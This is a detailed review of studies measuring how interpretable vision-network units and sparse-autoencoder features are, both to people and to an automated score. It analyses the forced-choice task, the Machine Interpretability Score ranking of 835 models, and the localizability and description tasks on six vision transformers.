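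Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, introduced the task to measure how much people learn about a unit from example images. The left side of the screen shows nine images that activate the unit least, and the right side shows nine that activate it most. Between them are two new photographs, one that activates the unit weakly and one that activates it strongly. The participant picks the one that belongs with the images on the right by clicking a number from 1 to 3 next to it, which also records how confident they are. There is no time limit, and after each answer a green frame marks the correct photograph. Participants without a background in neural networks heard a simpler explanation, in which a computer program has "favorite images" and they have to spot another one.

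Borowski and colleagues averaged the unit's activation map for each of 50,000 ImageNet images and ranked the images by that average. They took the examples on the right from the top 90, the strongly activating new photograph from places 91 to 110, and the weakly activating one from the bottom 20. Participants never had to judge an image from the middle of the ranking, and they never saw which part of an image the unit responds to. The researchers made the task easy because they wanted an upper limit on how much people can learn from examples.

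The tested units came from GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. Ten people who knew convolutional networks answered correctly 92% of the time when the examples were photographs, and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images optimized to activate the unit as much or as little as possible. With no examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they could not reliably answer from the two new photographs alone.

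A second experiment with 23 people varied the number of examples. Participants answered correctly 73% of the time when they saw a single strongly activating photograph, and 91% of the time when they saw nine photographs from each end of the activation range. Experts did no better than lay people, which suggested that later studies could recruit large numbers of participants online. Borowski and colleagues warned that the task doesn't show how helpful such images are for other purposes, such as comparing different networks.

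### Nine models, 767 units

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the task to compare networks with each other. They had two reasons to expect that larger models and larger training sets would help. Models trained on more data make decisions that are more like people's, perhaps because they rely on similar features of the image. Larger models also have more units, so they might have less need for superposition, and each unit might have a clearer meaning. The nine models let them compare several differences in design:

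| What differs | Models |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | from GoogLeNet (6.8 million) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Width or depth | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| Type of layer | ViT-B (transformer), ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) |
| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B, each trained on about 1 million ImageNet images or first on 400 million images with text (the CLIP versions) |
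| Resistance to adversarial images | ResNet-50, Robust ResNet-50 |

The robust ResNet-50 was trained to resist adversarial images, which contain small changes that people hardly notice but that make a network give a wrong label.

Zimmermann and colleagues drew 84 units from each model, choosing a layer at random and then a unit within it. Drawing from all units at once would have favoured the late layers of convolutional networks, which are usually the widest. (The published dataset has 767 units, slightly more than nine times 84.) For each unit, the researchers used ten different sets of images and collected three answers per set. A unit's human interpretability score is the share of these 30 answers that were correct, and a model's score is the average over its units.

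The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk with a long record of approved work. After some practice, each one answered 40 real trials and five obvious ones as attention checks. Zimmermann and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who failed two or more of the obvious trials, finished in under 135 seconds, or chose the same position on the screen more than 90% of the time, among other criteria. Of 133,310 responses, 76,000 passed, the equivalent of 1,900 people answering 40 trials each. The other 43% failed at least one check, including 10,570 that failed only because the worker had taken part before.

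They published all the responses as a dataset called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability. They estimate that testing every unit this way in GoogLeNet alone, which has about 7,000 units, would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000. They released the data partly so that others could develop automated scores, and Zimmermann and Brendel later helped develop one.

### An order with hardly any gaps

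With photographs as examples, all nine models scored around 80%. None scored higher than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, scored lower. Most differences between pairs of models were not statistically significant.

Zimmermann and colleagues designed the study to detect a gap of 10 percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice, and they concluded that no design choice made a practically relevant difference. Smaller gaps are hard to detect with 84 units per model. In their pilot study, the scores of single units had a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the difference between two models' averages has a standard error of 0.023. Two models therefore have to be about 4.5 points apart for a single comparison to be significant, and further apart when a researcher tests all 36 pairs at once. The data are good evidence that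 the models are roughly equal on this task, but they only weakly support any particular ranking.

Accuracy on ImageNet, which ranged from about 60% to 85%, also didn't predict the models' scores with photographs. With synthetic images, scores seemed to fall as accuracy rose. Models whose decisions are more like people's, according to a separate benchmark, didn't score higher.

GoogLeNet may rank first partly because of how the researchers chose layers. Following earlier studies, they took its units only from the last layers of each block. In the other convolutional networks, they took units from convolution layers, normalization layers and the outputs of blocks, and in the transformers from only one type of layer. If some types of layer have clearer units than others, these choices could explain part of a gap between two models.

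In the two CLIP models, later layers tended to be clearer than earlier ones. The rank correlation between a layer's position and its average score was 0.64 for the CLIP ViT-B and 0.39 for the CLIP ResNet-50. In the other seven models it was between −0.16 and 0.28 and never significant. A ranking based only on late layers, like the one in Network Dissection, would probably place the CLIP models higher than this one does.

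The order of the models also changes with the kind of example. The robust ResNet-50 did not stand out with photographs, but with synthetic images it scored significantly higher than every model except GoogLeNet. In all seven models tested with both kinds, people did worse with synthetic images than with photographs. The two ViTs were not tested with synthetic images because Zimmermann and colleagues found no method they trusted for producing them. Within a model, the units that people understood from photographs were often not the ones they understood from synthetic images. The rank correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.11 in the ordinary ResNet-50 to 0.46 in the WideResNet-50. A unit's score therefore measures how well a particular set of examples explains the unit, and only indirectly how clear the unit is.

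Scores differ far more between units of one model than between models, and it isn't obvious what makes a unit easy to understand. Zimmermann and colleagues expected units to be easier if they respond strongly in one small part of an image rather than diffusely, or if they respond to few images rather than many. They found no reliable relationship in either case.

### When the choice gets harder

In the standard version, the two new photographs come from opposite extremes of the unit's activations, so a person can do well without knowing how the unit responds to most images. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with less extreme photographs. They kept the same examples but took the strongly activating photograph from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and chose a less extreme weakly activating one too.

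The share of correct answers dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile and kept falling at the 95th and 85th. The researchers tried a harder version with synthetic examples only for the ordinary ResNet-50, and people did little better than guessing. The researchers conclude that people's understanding of a unit's overall behaviour is quite limited.

The step to the 99th percentile covers a lot of images, although the paper describes it as small. In the standard version, the strongly activating photograph ranks around 200th among ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. At the 99th percentile, about 12,000 images activate the unit more, and at the 85th, about 180,000 do.

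This is a problem for units with a narrow meaning. Suppose a unit responds perfectly to one breed of dog. ImageNet has about 1,200 images of each class, so the image ranked 200th shows the right breed, but the one ranked 12,000th shows something else, such as a similar breed or a fox. Even a person who understands the unit completely may then have little basis for an answer. A unit for dogs in general would have this problem only further down the ranking, because ImageNet's 118 breeds add up to about 140,000 images. The images at the 99th and 95th percentiles would still show dogs, though the one at the 85th wouldn't. The harder versions therefore favour units with broad meanings, whether or not people understand them better.

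Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether a unit's activations might form several separate peaks. The examples could then come from one peak and the new photographs from another, where the unit responds to something else. They plotted the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly. This is only weak reassurance, because the harder versions used two other networks, and what a unit responds to can change even when the curve is smooth. In the ResNet-18 that La Rosa and colleagues studied, most units had unrelated labels at different levels of activation. If the same is true here, people failed partly because nine of the strongest images show little about what the unit does at lower levels. People still failed to understand the unit, but that failure is due as much to the examples as to the model.

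More importantly for rankings, nearly all units became harder, but by very different amounts, and a high score in the standard version didn't reliably predict a high score in the harder ones. Some of this variation is noise, since with 30 responses, the measured score of a unit with a true score of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.07. The researchers also mistakenly used partly different units at different difficulties, with only 63 of 80 in common, but the overall drop was much the same when they looked only at those 63.

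A harder version of the task can change the order of the models only if some units lose more points than others. Suppose model A has mostly narrow units and scores 0.84 in the standard version and 0.62 at the 99th percentile, while model B has mostly broad units and scores 0.80 and 0.70. A leads in the standard version and B in the harder one. Both results are correct, because the standard version measures how well people recognise what activates a unit most, and the harder one measures how well they predict its response to less extreme images.

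The nine real models scored so close together in the standard version that their ranking could change if a harder version lowered some scores slightly more than others. The study does not show whether this would happen, because seven of the nine models, including GoogLeNet, have scores at only one difficulty.

### Correct answers without useful examples

Guessing should give a score of 50%, but people can also get a trial right by working out what the unit does *not* respond to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit whose least activating images show corn. If one of the two new photographs also shows corn, a person can correctly choose the other without knowing what the images on the right have in common.

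To measure how often this works, Colin and colleagues took two of the nine models and replaced each unit's nine most activating images with images from the middle of its range, ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000. People can learn little or nothing from these images about what activates the unit, so those who relied on them should have been right half the time.

| Model | Participants | Trials | Correct answers | 95% interval |
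|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 2,480 | 60.0% | 58.1% to 62.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 46 | 1,840 | 53.6% | 51.3% to 55.9% |

Both results are above 50%, and the intervals don't overlap. The intervals are somewhat too narrow, though, because they treat every trial as independent, and answers from one person or about one unit tend to be alike. The extra correct answers probably came from the least activating images, because people in the experiment on GoogLeNet were close to chance when they saw no examples. There were already hints of this in that experiment. Three participants said the least activating images were important to their decisions, and Borowski and colleagues said they were often surprised when people found the right answer.

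Knowing that corn suppresses a unit is real knowledge about the unit, but most people would take a high score to mean that participants know what activates it. Because the shortcut helps more with one model than with the other, the same score can reflect different amounts of understanding. In the 2024 experiment on units and learned features by Colin and colleagues, people also saw contrasting images, so its comparison of ResNet-50 with VGG-16 may have the same weakness.

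### Two ways to correct for the shortcut

Colin and colleagues give the original scores as 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. The order reverses when they subtract each model's baseline. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline, while ViT-B/32 is 26.4 points above its own (they give 27, presumably from unrounded scores).

Subtracting the baseline gives models with higher baselines a lower maximum score. If people answered every question correctly for both models, ResNet-50 would get 40 points and ViT-B/32 would get 46.4, so ViT-B/32 would rank higher even though people understood both perfectly.

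The usual correction for guessing avoids this. Suppose that people understand the examples in a share $k$ of the trials and always get those right, and that in the rest they do as well as people in the control experiment, who were right with probability $b$. The total score is then $s = k + (1-k)b$, which gives

$$k = \frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

This divides the gain over the baseline by the largest possible gain. The result is 0.230/0.400, or 57.5%, for ResNet-50 and 0.264/0.464, or 56.9%, for ViT-B/32.

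| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% | ResNet-50 |
| Score minus baseline | 23.0 points | 26.4 points | ViT-B/32 |
| Gain divided by the room left | 57.5% | 56.9% | nearly tied |

The last gap is smaller than the rounding error. If ResNet-50's score were 82.5% instead of 83%, its corrected value would be 56.3%, below that of ViT-B/32. The uncertainty in the baselines matters even more. Across the 95% interval of each model's baseline, the corrected value ranges from 55.3% to 59.4% for ResNet-50 and from 54.6% to 58.9% for ViT-B/32.

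Division also assumes that people use the shortcut equally well whether or not a unit is easy to understand. If the shortcut instead works only in trials that people would have got right anyway, it adds nothing to the original scores. The correct baseline is then 50% for both models, and the corrected values are 66% and 60%, with ResNet-50 ahead again. The control experiment may also overstate how much the shortcut contributed in the original study, because people who can't make sense of the images on the right have more reason to study those on the left.

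The control is therefore better evidence that raw scores aren't comparable between models than that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand. The standard error of a difference between two models is about 2.3 points, so neither the original lead of 3 points nor the reversed lead of 3.4 is clearly more than chance. The other seven models have no measured baseline. Because the two measured baselines differ by more than 6 points and all nine scores lie near 80%, correcting for baselines could put the nine models in almost any order.

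### The case for the task

Zimmermann and colleagues defended the task three years before the control experiment. They accept that a different task might give different results, but argue that this one closely matches how researchers study units in practice, by looking at the images that activate them most. They also used the two most common kinds of example and found no benefit from scale with either. They answer the objection that single units may be the wrong thing to test by pointing out that people did better than chance, so looking at units can't be entirely misguided. They add that this doesn't rule out features spread over many units.

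The defence is fair for the strongly activating images, but it doesn't extend to the least activating ones, because researchers don't usually look at them. Borowski and colleagues note that publications often show a single strongly activating image, sometimes several, and only occasionally images from both ends of the activation range. They also found that people tend to do better when they see both ends, though part of that gain may come from ruling out the wrong answer. The reply about chance is also weaker than it was in 2023, since people can beat 50% without informative examples of what activates a unit. They still scored more than 20 points higher with the real examples in both models, so they do learn something from them.

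Researchers who study a unit also rarely have to choose between two photographs from opposite ends of its range. They want to describe what the unit responds to, or to recognize its activity in an image they haven't seen before. Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with tasks of that kind, so participants could not answer by ruling out a wrong photograph.

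## An automated score for 835 models

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) kept the forced-choice task but replaced the participants with a program. The human study of nine models had cost at least $12,000, and they estimate that asking people about every unit in 835 models would cost more than a billion dollars. The program needs about 1,000 hours on a graphics processor. Zimmermann and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that if a program could estimate how well people understand a unit, developers could use it to train models to be easier to understand.

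### How the program takes the test

For each unit, the program finds the 200 ImageNet training images that activate it most and the 200 that activate it least. From each group, the 180 most extreme images serve as examples and the other 20 as new images. That is enough for 20 trials, each with nine examples of each kind and one pair of new images.

The program measures how much each new image looks like the examples, whereas a person would look for a pattern that the examples share. To measure this, it uses DreamSim, a similarity model that combines several vision networks fine-tuned to match people's judgements of how alike two images are. DreamSim turns each image into a list of numbers, and the similarity $f$ of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists.

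Let $E^+$ be the nine strongly activating examples and $E^-$ the nine weakly activating ones. For a new image $q$, the program averages its similarity to each set and takes the difference:

$$s(q, E) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{e \in E} f(q, e), \qquad \Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

It does this for both new images, $q^+$, which activates the unit strongly, and $q^-$, which activates it weakly. A sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns the result into a probability of choosing correctly:

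$$p = \sigma\left(\frac{\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)}{0.16}\right)$$

The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) of a unit is the average of $p$ over its 20 trials, and a model's score is the average over its units.

As printed in the paper, this formula multiplies the difference by 0.16 instead of dividing by it. If the similarities are plain cosines, the program can't have computed the published scores that way. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the difference can't exceed 4 and $p$ can't rise above about 0.65, yet some units score 0.99. Division gives values in the right range.

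Here is one trial with invented similarities, for a unit that responds to stripes.

| New image | Similarity to strongly activating examples | Similarity to weakly activating examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra (activates the unit strongly) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Boat (activates the unit weakly) | 0.28 | 0.36 | −0.08 |

The two differences are 0.28 apart. Dividing by 0.16 gives 1.75, and the sigmoid turns this into a probability of 0.85.

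The constant 0.16 is the only number that Zimmermann and colleagues fitted to human answers. They chose it using a random 5% of the units that people had tested, about 38 units, so that the scores would cover roughly the same range as people's. Fitting only one number leaves little risk of overfitting to the human data, but the constant can affect the order of units. Suppose the difference is 0.2 in every trial for unit X, while for unit Y it is 0.5 in half the trials and 0 in the rest. X scores higher with a constant of 0.16 (0.78 to 0.73), but Y scores higher with a constant of 0.5 (0.62 to 0.60). They report tests with other similarity functions and other numbers of trials, but not with other values of the constant.

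### Agreement with people

The program's average scores and the human averages have a Pearson correlation of 0.98, where 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and a rank correlation of 0.94. These figures cover 14 experimental conditions but only nine models, because the human study tested two of the models in several settings. The five extra conditions are most likely the versions of the task with less extreme new images.

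Including harder trials makes a high correlation easier to reach because they lower both human and automated scores. Suppose both measures put the five extra conditions last and in the same order. The expected rank correlation over all 14 conditions would then be 0.74 even if the two measures were unrelated for the nine models in the standard version. Under the same assumption, the reported 0.94 corresponds to just under 0.8 for the nine models alone. That is still statistically significant, but several models could rank differently on the two measures. The human ranking is also uncertain, because most of the differences between the nine models were too small to be significant.

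Comparing single units gives stronger evidence, since it doesn't depend on a handful of averages. Across all the units that people had tested, the Pearson and rank correlations between the program's scores and the human scores are both 0.80. Even a perfect program could not reach 1, because chance affects the human scores. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated new answers for every unit and estimated that the highest possible correlation is 0.82. The program is so close to that limit that showing an improvement would probably require more human answers.

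They also used the program to make predictions about untested units. In both GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest automated scores (averaging 0.99) and the 42 with the lowest (averaging 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in the ResNet-50). They then gave the usual task to 236 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. People did best on the highest-scoring units and worst on the lowest-scoring ones, with the randomly chosen units from the earlier study in between. For the new units, the Pearson correlation between human and automated scores was 0.85.

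This is a good test of whether the program can find very clear and very unclear units, but a weaker test of the ranking. Choosing units from both extremes raises the correlation, and the model averages being ranked are much closer together than 0.99 and 0.59. Both networks are also convolutional, so the experiment included no transformer units.

Agreement with people on the forced-choice task also doesn't show that the task measures understanding. People can sometimes rule out the wrong image without knowing what activates the unit, and the program reproduces this known weakness of the task. In the invented trial, the total difference of 0.28 has two parts. The zebra is more similar than the boat to the strongly activating examples, by 0.22, and less similar to the weakly activating examples, by 0.06. If the strongly activating examples were uninformative, making the first part 0, the program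 would still give the zebra a probability of 0.59. A model's score can therefore be higher because its weakly activating images look more alike than another model's, even if its units are no clearer.

### The order of 835 models

Almost all of the 835 models come from timm, a public library of image models, and all of them were trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. Together they have more than 70 million units, not counting their first and last layers or units whose activation never changes. The models' average scores range from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet has the highest average, as it did when people took the test.

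The whole range is therefore about 11 percentage points. In the human study, a gap had to be 10 points to matter in practice, and by that standard only models from opposite ends of the ranking differ noticeably. Most of the 835 models are in the middle, where the averages are even closer together.

With about 84,000 units per model on average, chance in the choice of units hardly affects the ranking, but an error that affects a whole model can change its rank a lot. If the 835 averages were evenly spaced, a model whose average the program overestimated by 0.01 would move past about 76 others. It would move past more in the middle of the ranking, where the averages are closer together.

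Models differ mostly in their least interpretable units. The 95th percentile of unit scores is about 0.95 in almost every model, but the 5th percentile varies a lot. Some models have two groups of units, one with scores much like those of other models and another with scores just above 0.5, where the program is close to guessing. The four models with the widest spread of scores are all ResMLP or gMixer networks, which use neither convolution nor attention.

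The average doesn't show this difference. Suppose 10% of the units in model A score 0.52 and the rest score 0.90, while every unit in model B scores 0.862. Both models average 0.862. Someone who can choose which units to study would prefer A, because most of its units are clearer than B's. Someone who has to account for every unit might prefer B, because a tenth of A's units are almost unreadable.

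Scoring sparse autoencoder features instead of units can also change the result considerably. In one layer of a ResNet-50, the units averaged 0.854, while sparse autoencoders with ten times as many features as the layer had units averaged up to 0.922. That gain is more than half the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the 835 models. In a GoogLeNet layer whose units already averaged 0.912, sparse autoencoders made little difference.

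### Accuracy

More accurate models tend to have lower scores. The paper gives the Pearson correlation between score and ImageNet accuracy as −0.50 in its text and −0.54 in its plot, so accuracy accounts for 25% to 29% of the variation in the scores. This is a stronger link than the human study found, since accuracy made no clear difference for photographs there.

The relationship between accuracy and interpretability score is weak enough that a developer can gain a lot of accuracy for a small loss in score. The following models are among those that no other model beats on both measures.

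| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average MIS |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalization | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 small (a vision transformer) | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 88.1% | 0.864 |

The ResNet-50 in this table is 12 points more accurate than GoogLeNet but scores only 0.007 lower. The transformer is another 4.5 points more accurate and scores above most of the range. A model can therefore be highly accurate without scoring low, although the most accurate models do score lower.

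The 835 models also provide fewer than 835 independent pieces of evidence. They include at least 18 versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in how they were trained, and newer families tend to differ from older ones in architecture, training data and accuracy all at once. Other automated measures don't show the same pattern. With the measures in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), the less accurate convolutional models usually score lower.

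### Layers

The type of layer has a small but statistically significant effect on a unit's score. Units in linear layers, where each unit combines all the inputs, score highest on average, followed by those in convolutional, batch normalization and layer normalization layers. A model's rank therefore depends partly on which types of layer it has and which of them the researchers counted. In vision transformers, they counted only certain linear layers.

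Within a model, the average score starts high in the earliest layers, falls over the first fifth of the network, then rises steadily and drops again in the last tenth. Wider layers also tend to score higher than narrower ones in the same network. Zimmermann and colleagues sorted the layers into groups of similar depth or width and correlated the group averages, which makes the effects look strong. The rank correlations for individual layers, given in the paper's appendix, are much lower.

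| Type of layer | Depth, group averages | Depth, individual layers | Width, group averages | Width, individual layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional and linear | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Batch normalization | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Layer normalization | 0.85 | 0.45 | – | – |
| Group normalization | 0.00 | −0.03 | – | – |

Averaging within a group removes the large differences between layers of similar depth or width. The group averages show a trend, but a layer's width is a poor predictor of its score.

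Zimmermann and colleagues take the result for width as a hint that wider layers could make a model more interpretable, as the superposition hypothesis would predict. They acknowledge that depth could explain part of the result, since deeper layers are often wider. The result also compares layers within the same network, so it doesn't show that wider networks score higher. Going by the labels in the paper's plot, WideResNet-50 ranks slightly below the ordinary ResNet-50.

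The automated ranking averages over all units, so wider layers count more. A layer with 2,048 units has eight times the weight of one with 256. The human study weighted every layer equally, so the two rankings could differ even if the program's score for every unit matched the human score.

### Training

Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images, and scored it after each one. The untrained network scored above 0.5, and its units seemed to respond largely to colour. The average score rose to around 0.93 after one epoch, mostly because of the later layers, then declined for the rest of training while accuracy increased.

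The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours and basic shapes, because these quickly improve its performance. Blue in an image, for example, makes a fish somewhat more likely. More complex features, which are harder to recognise, later replace the simple ones. Example images for a few units whose scores fell sharply fit this explanation, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis, based on one network.

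The peak of 0.93 is higher than the average of any of the 835 finished models. If the explanation is right, a network can rank first because its units respond to simple things, before it has learned most of what it needs to classify images well. A person might correctly identify all of those units and still learn little about how a fully trained network tells two breeds of dog apart. The paper also warns that developers could produce models that score very well while people still can't follow how they reach decisions.

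### Another similarity function or harder trials

DreamSim is built from vision networks, some of them trained on images with text in the same way as CLIP. This could favour models that represent images as DreamSim does, because a unit scores well if it responds to images that DreamSim rates as similar, even if people see less in common between them. The CLIP version of ViT-B/32 appears to rank last among the nine models that people tested, so there is no sign of a simple advantage for models related to CLIP. But one model isn't enough to rule out subtler effects, and the human answers that could reveal them cover only nine models.

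Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the comparison with people using two older similarity functions, LPIPS and DISTS, which use networks trained on ImageNet.

| Similarity function | Networks it uses | Rank correlation with people over 14 conditions | Rank correlation with people over units |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | Several recent networks | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| DISTS | VGG-16 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| LPIPS | AlexNet | 0.95 | about 0.5 |

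The choice of image-similarity measure makes almost no difference to the averages for the 14 conditions. LPIPS does no worse than DreamSim on them, although it matches people much less well on single units. This makes large gaps between averages more trustworthy, but it also means that a high correlation on averages is easy to get. The correlations of 0.98 and 0.94 therefore can't show that DreamSim is accurate enough to separate models with nearly equal scores. In SemanticLens, too, agreement with people depended on the network used to compare images, and was generally better with more recent and capable ones.

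The sensitivity study covers only the models that people had tested. For the other 826, the paper gives scores from DreamSim alone, so it doesn't show how many would change rank if the scores came from LPIPS or DISTS instead.

A second ranking of all 835 models uses harder trials, in which the new images come from the 2nd and 98th percentiles of each unit's activations instead of the extremes. GoogLeNet still leads the nine human-tested models, followed by the CLIP version of ResNet-50, but the models behind them change places. Going by the labels in the two plots, the ordinary ResNet-50 falls from third to sixth among the nine, and the robust ResNet-50 rises from fifth to third. The rank correlation between the two orders of these nine is 0.83. Both rankings use the same similarity function and units, so making the trials harder is enough to reorder the models in the middle.

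Recomputing the ranking with another similarity function, such as LPIPS or DISTS, would take little extra work. Most of the computing time goes into running images through each model to find the ones that activate its units most and least, and those images would stay the same. The researchers would only need to compare them again with the new function and record which pairs of models keep their order.

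## Six vision transformers compared by asking people to locate and describe features

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, the May 2026 paper with the control experiment on the forced-choice task, Colin and colleagues replaced that task with two others. In the first, people saw a single new image and clicked where they expected a feature to respond. In the second, they described a feature in their own words. Colin and colleagues call success at the first task localizability and success at the second semanticity. A feature can be high in one and low in the other, for instance if people can reliably point to it but can't describe it.

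### The models and their features

Two of the six vision transformers, ViT-S and ViT-B, are supervised, meaning that they learned from labelled images. ViT-S is smaller, with 384 units in the tested layer compared with 768 in ViT-B. The other four are foundation models of the same size as ViT-B. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text.

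The researchers tested learned features instead of units. For each model, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer's activations for 1.28 million ImageNet images, with ten times as many features as the layer has units and 38 active features per image patch. They then chose the features to test in three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on the model's activations to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes, leaving the model itself unchanged.
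2. Draw one image at random from each of the 559 broader categories behind these classes. All six models share these 559 images.
3. For each image, keep the three features that contribute most to the classifier's prediction, where a feature's contribution is its value multiplied by how fast the prediction changes with that value. Skip features that are active on more than 10% of patches.

Each model has 1,677 trials. One feature can matter for several images, so there are fewer different features than trials, ranging from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B.

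Using the same images for every model has a clear advantage over drawing units at random, because no model is marked down for features that don't affect its decisions. For example, people see the feature that each model relies on most to recognise the same traffic light. But the method ties the comparison to ImageNet. If the supervised models learned ImageNet's own classes, as supervised ViTs usually do, their most important features may correspond closely to things that have names, while a foundation model may organise images in a way that suits other tasks. Broden may favour networks trained on scenes for a similar reason. Testing the models on images and classes that none of them was trained on would show how much this matters.

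Zimmermann and colleagues collected 30 answers per unit, but here each trial got only about one. Colin and colleagues based this choice on a pilot with 80 DINOv2 units. When they drew 30 of the 80 units at random, the average score varied by about 0.014 from draw to draw. When they kept all 80 units but used only three answers about a single image for each, it varied by 0.028. The variation they report for draws of 60 units, 0.006, is too low because any two such draws share most of their units. Judging by the spread in the smaller draws, the figure for 60 new units from a large layer would be about 0.013. Testing many features once is still the better use of the money, and it made the study cheap. About 440 people took part through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, at $2.95 each. The total was about $1,300 before fees, compared with about $12,000 for the 2023 study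 of nine models.

### How a click becomes a score

To learn what a feature responds to, participants saw a synthetic image optimized to activate it, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a method that hides random parts of an image many times and records the model's output each time. A pixel's value is roughly the average output over the versions in which that pixel is visible (*Explaining by Removing*, 2020). RISE enlarges its masks from a coarse grid, so the heatmaps can't show fine detail.

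The participant then clicks on a new image, and the researchers look up the clicked place in that image's own heatmap, which they have blurred slightly. Let $p$ be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than the value at the click, and $p_\mu$ the share whose value is no higher than the heatmap's average. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

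A click on the highest value in the heatmap scores 1, and a click on an average value scores 0.5. For example, if a feature responds in one small area and 70% of the pixels lie below the average, a click on a pixel hotter than 85% of the others scores 0.75. If the feature is more diffuse and 55% of the pixels lie below the average, a click at the same percentile scores 0.83.

Colin and colleagues call this score chance-anchored, because an average value in the heatmap always corresponds to 0.5. But a person who clicks at random doesn't score 0.5 on average. Random clicks are equally likely to hit any percentile, so their expected score is

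$$0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$$

which equals 0.5 only when half the pixels lie below the average. It is 0.40 for the first feature in the example and 0.475 for the second. In an earlier version of the paper, Colin and colleagues claimed that random clicks score 0.5 for every feature, but they have since removed that sentence. The baseline therefore still differs between features, as it did in the forced-choice task. The error probably works against models with small, focused features, which turned out to score highest, so it doesn't explain their lead.

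People could also do well by clicking on the main object in the picture. The researchers warned participants that the feature isn't necessarily part of that object, but they chose each feature for its importance in classifying the image, so it often will be. Someone who clicks on the turtle in every picture of a turtle could score well above 0.5 without understanding any of the features. This shortcut would help most with models whose important features cover the labelled object, which may well be true of supervised models. Repeating the clicking task with uninformative examples, as in the earlier control experiment, would measure this effect, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

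### How a description becomes a score

For the second task, the researchers divided each model's features into ten groups by localizability and drew about 30 from each, or 300 per model. Participants wrote a short description of each feature and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. Several people described the same feature, which makes two scores possible.

Plausibility measures how well a description fits the images. The researchers cut a square around the hottest point of each of the nine photographs, covering about a fifth of the picture. They used CLIP to compute the cosine similarity between the description and each square, and averaged the nine values. CLIP similarities between texts and images are always low, so the scores only range from 0.13 to 0.35. Pairing descriptions with images from other features gives 0.19, which serves as the chance level. Precise descriptions are easier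 to tell from general ones with the squares than with whole photographs. In the paper's example, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both score 0.312 on the whole photographs, but on the squares the longer description scores 0.290 and the shorter one 0.261.

Plausibility considers only images that activate the feature, so it shares recall's weakness and can't fully penalize a description that is too broad.

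Agreement measures whether different people describe a feature in similar ways. A language model called MPNet turns each description into a list of numbers, and the score is the average cosine similarity between descriptions of the same feature. Calculating the score requires no images, but people can agree on a wrong answer. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit for feathers. The photographs that activate it most would probably all show birds, so several people might write "bird" and give the unit a high agreement score. The heatmaps should make this mistake less common if they are sharp enough to separate the feathers from the rest of the bird.

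### The order of the six models

The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people, after excluding those who failed practice trials or attention checks or took an unusually long or short time. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a conference abstract by Colin, Oliver and Serre, gives 228 participants for the clicking task, which leaves 149 for the descriptions. For each model, the table shows the median localizability, plausibility and agreement, and the average confidence.

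| Model | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

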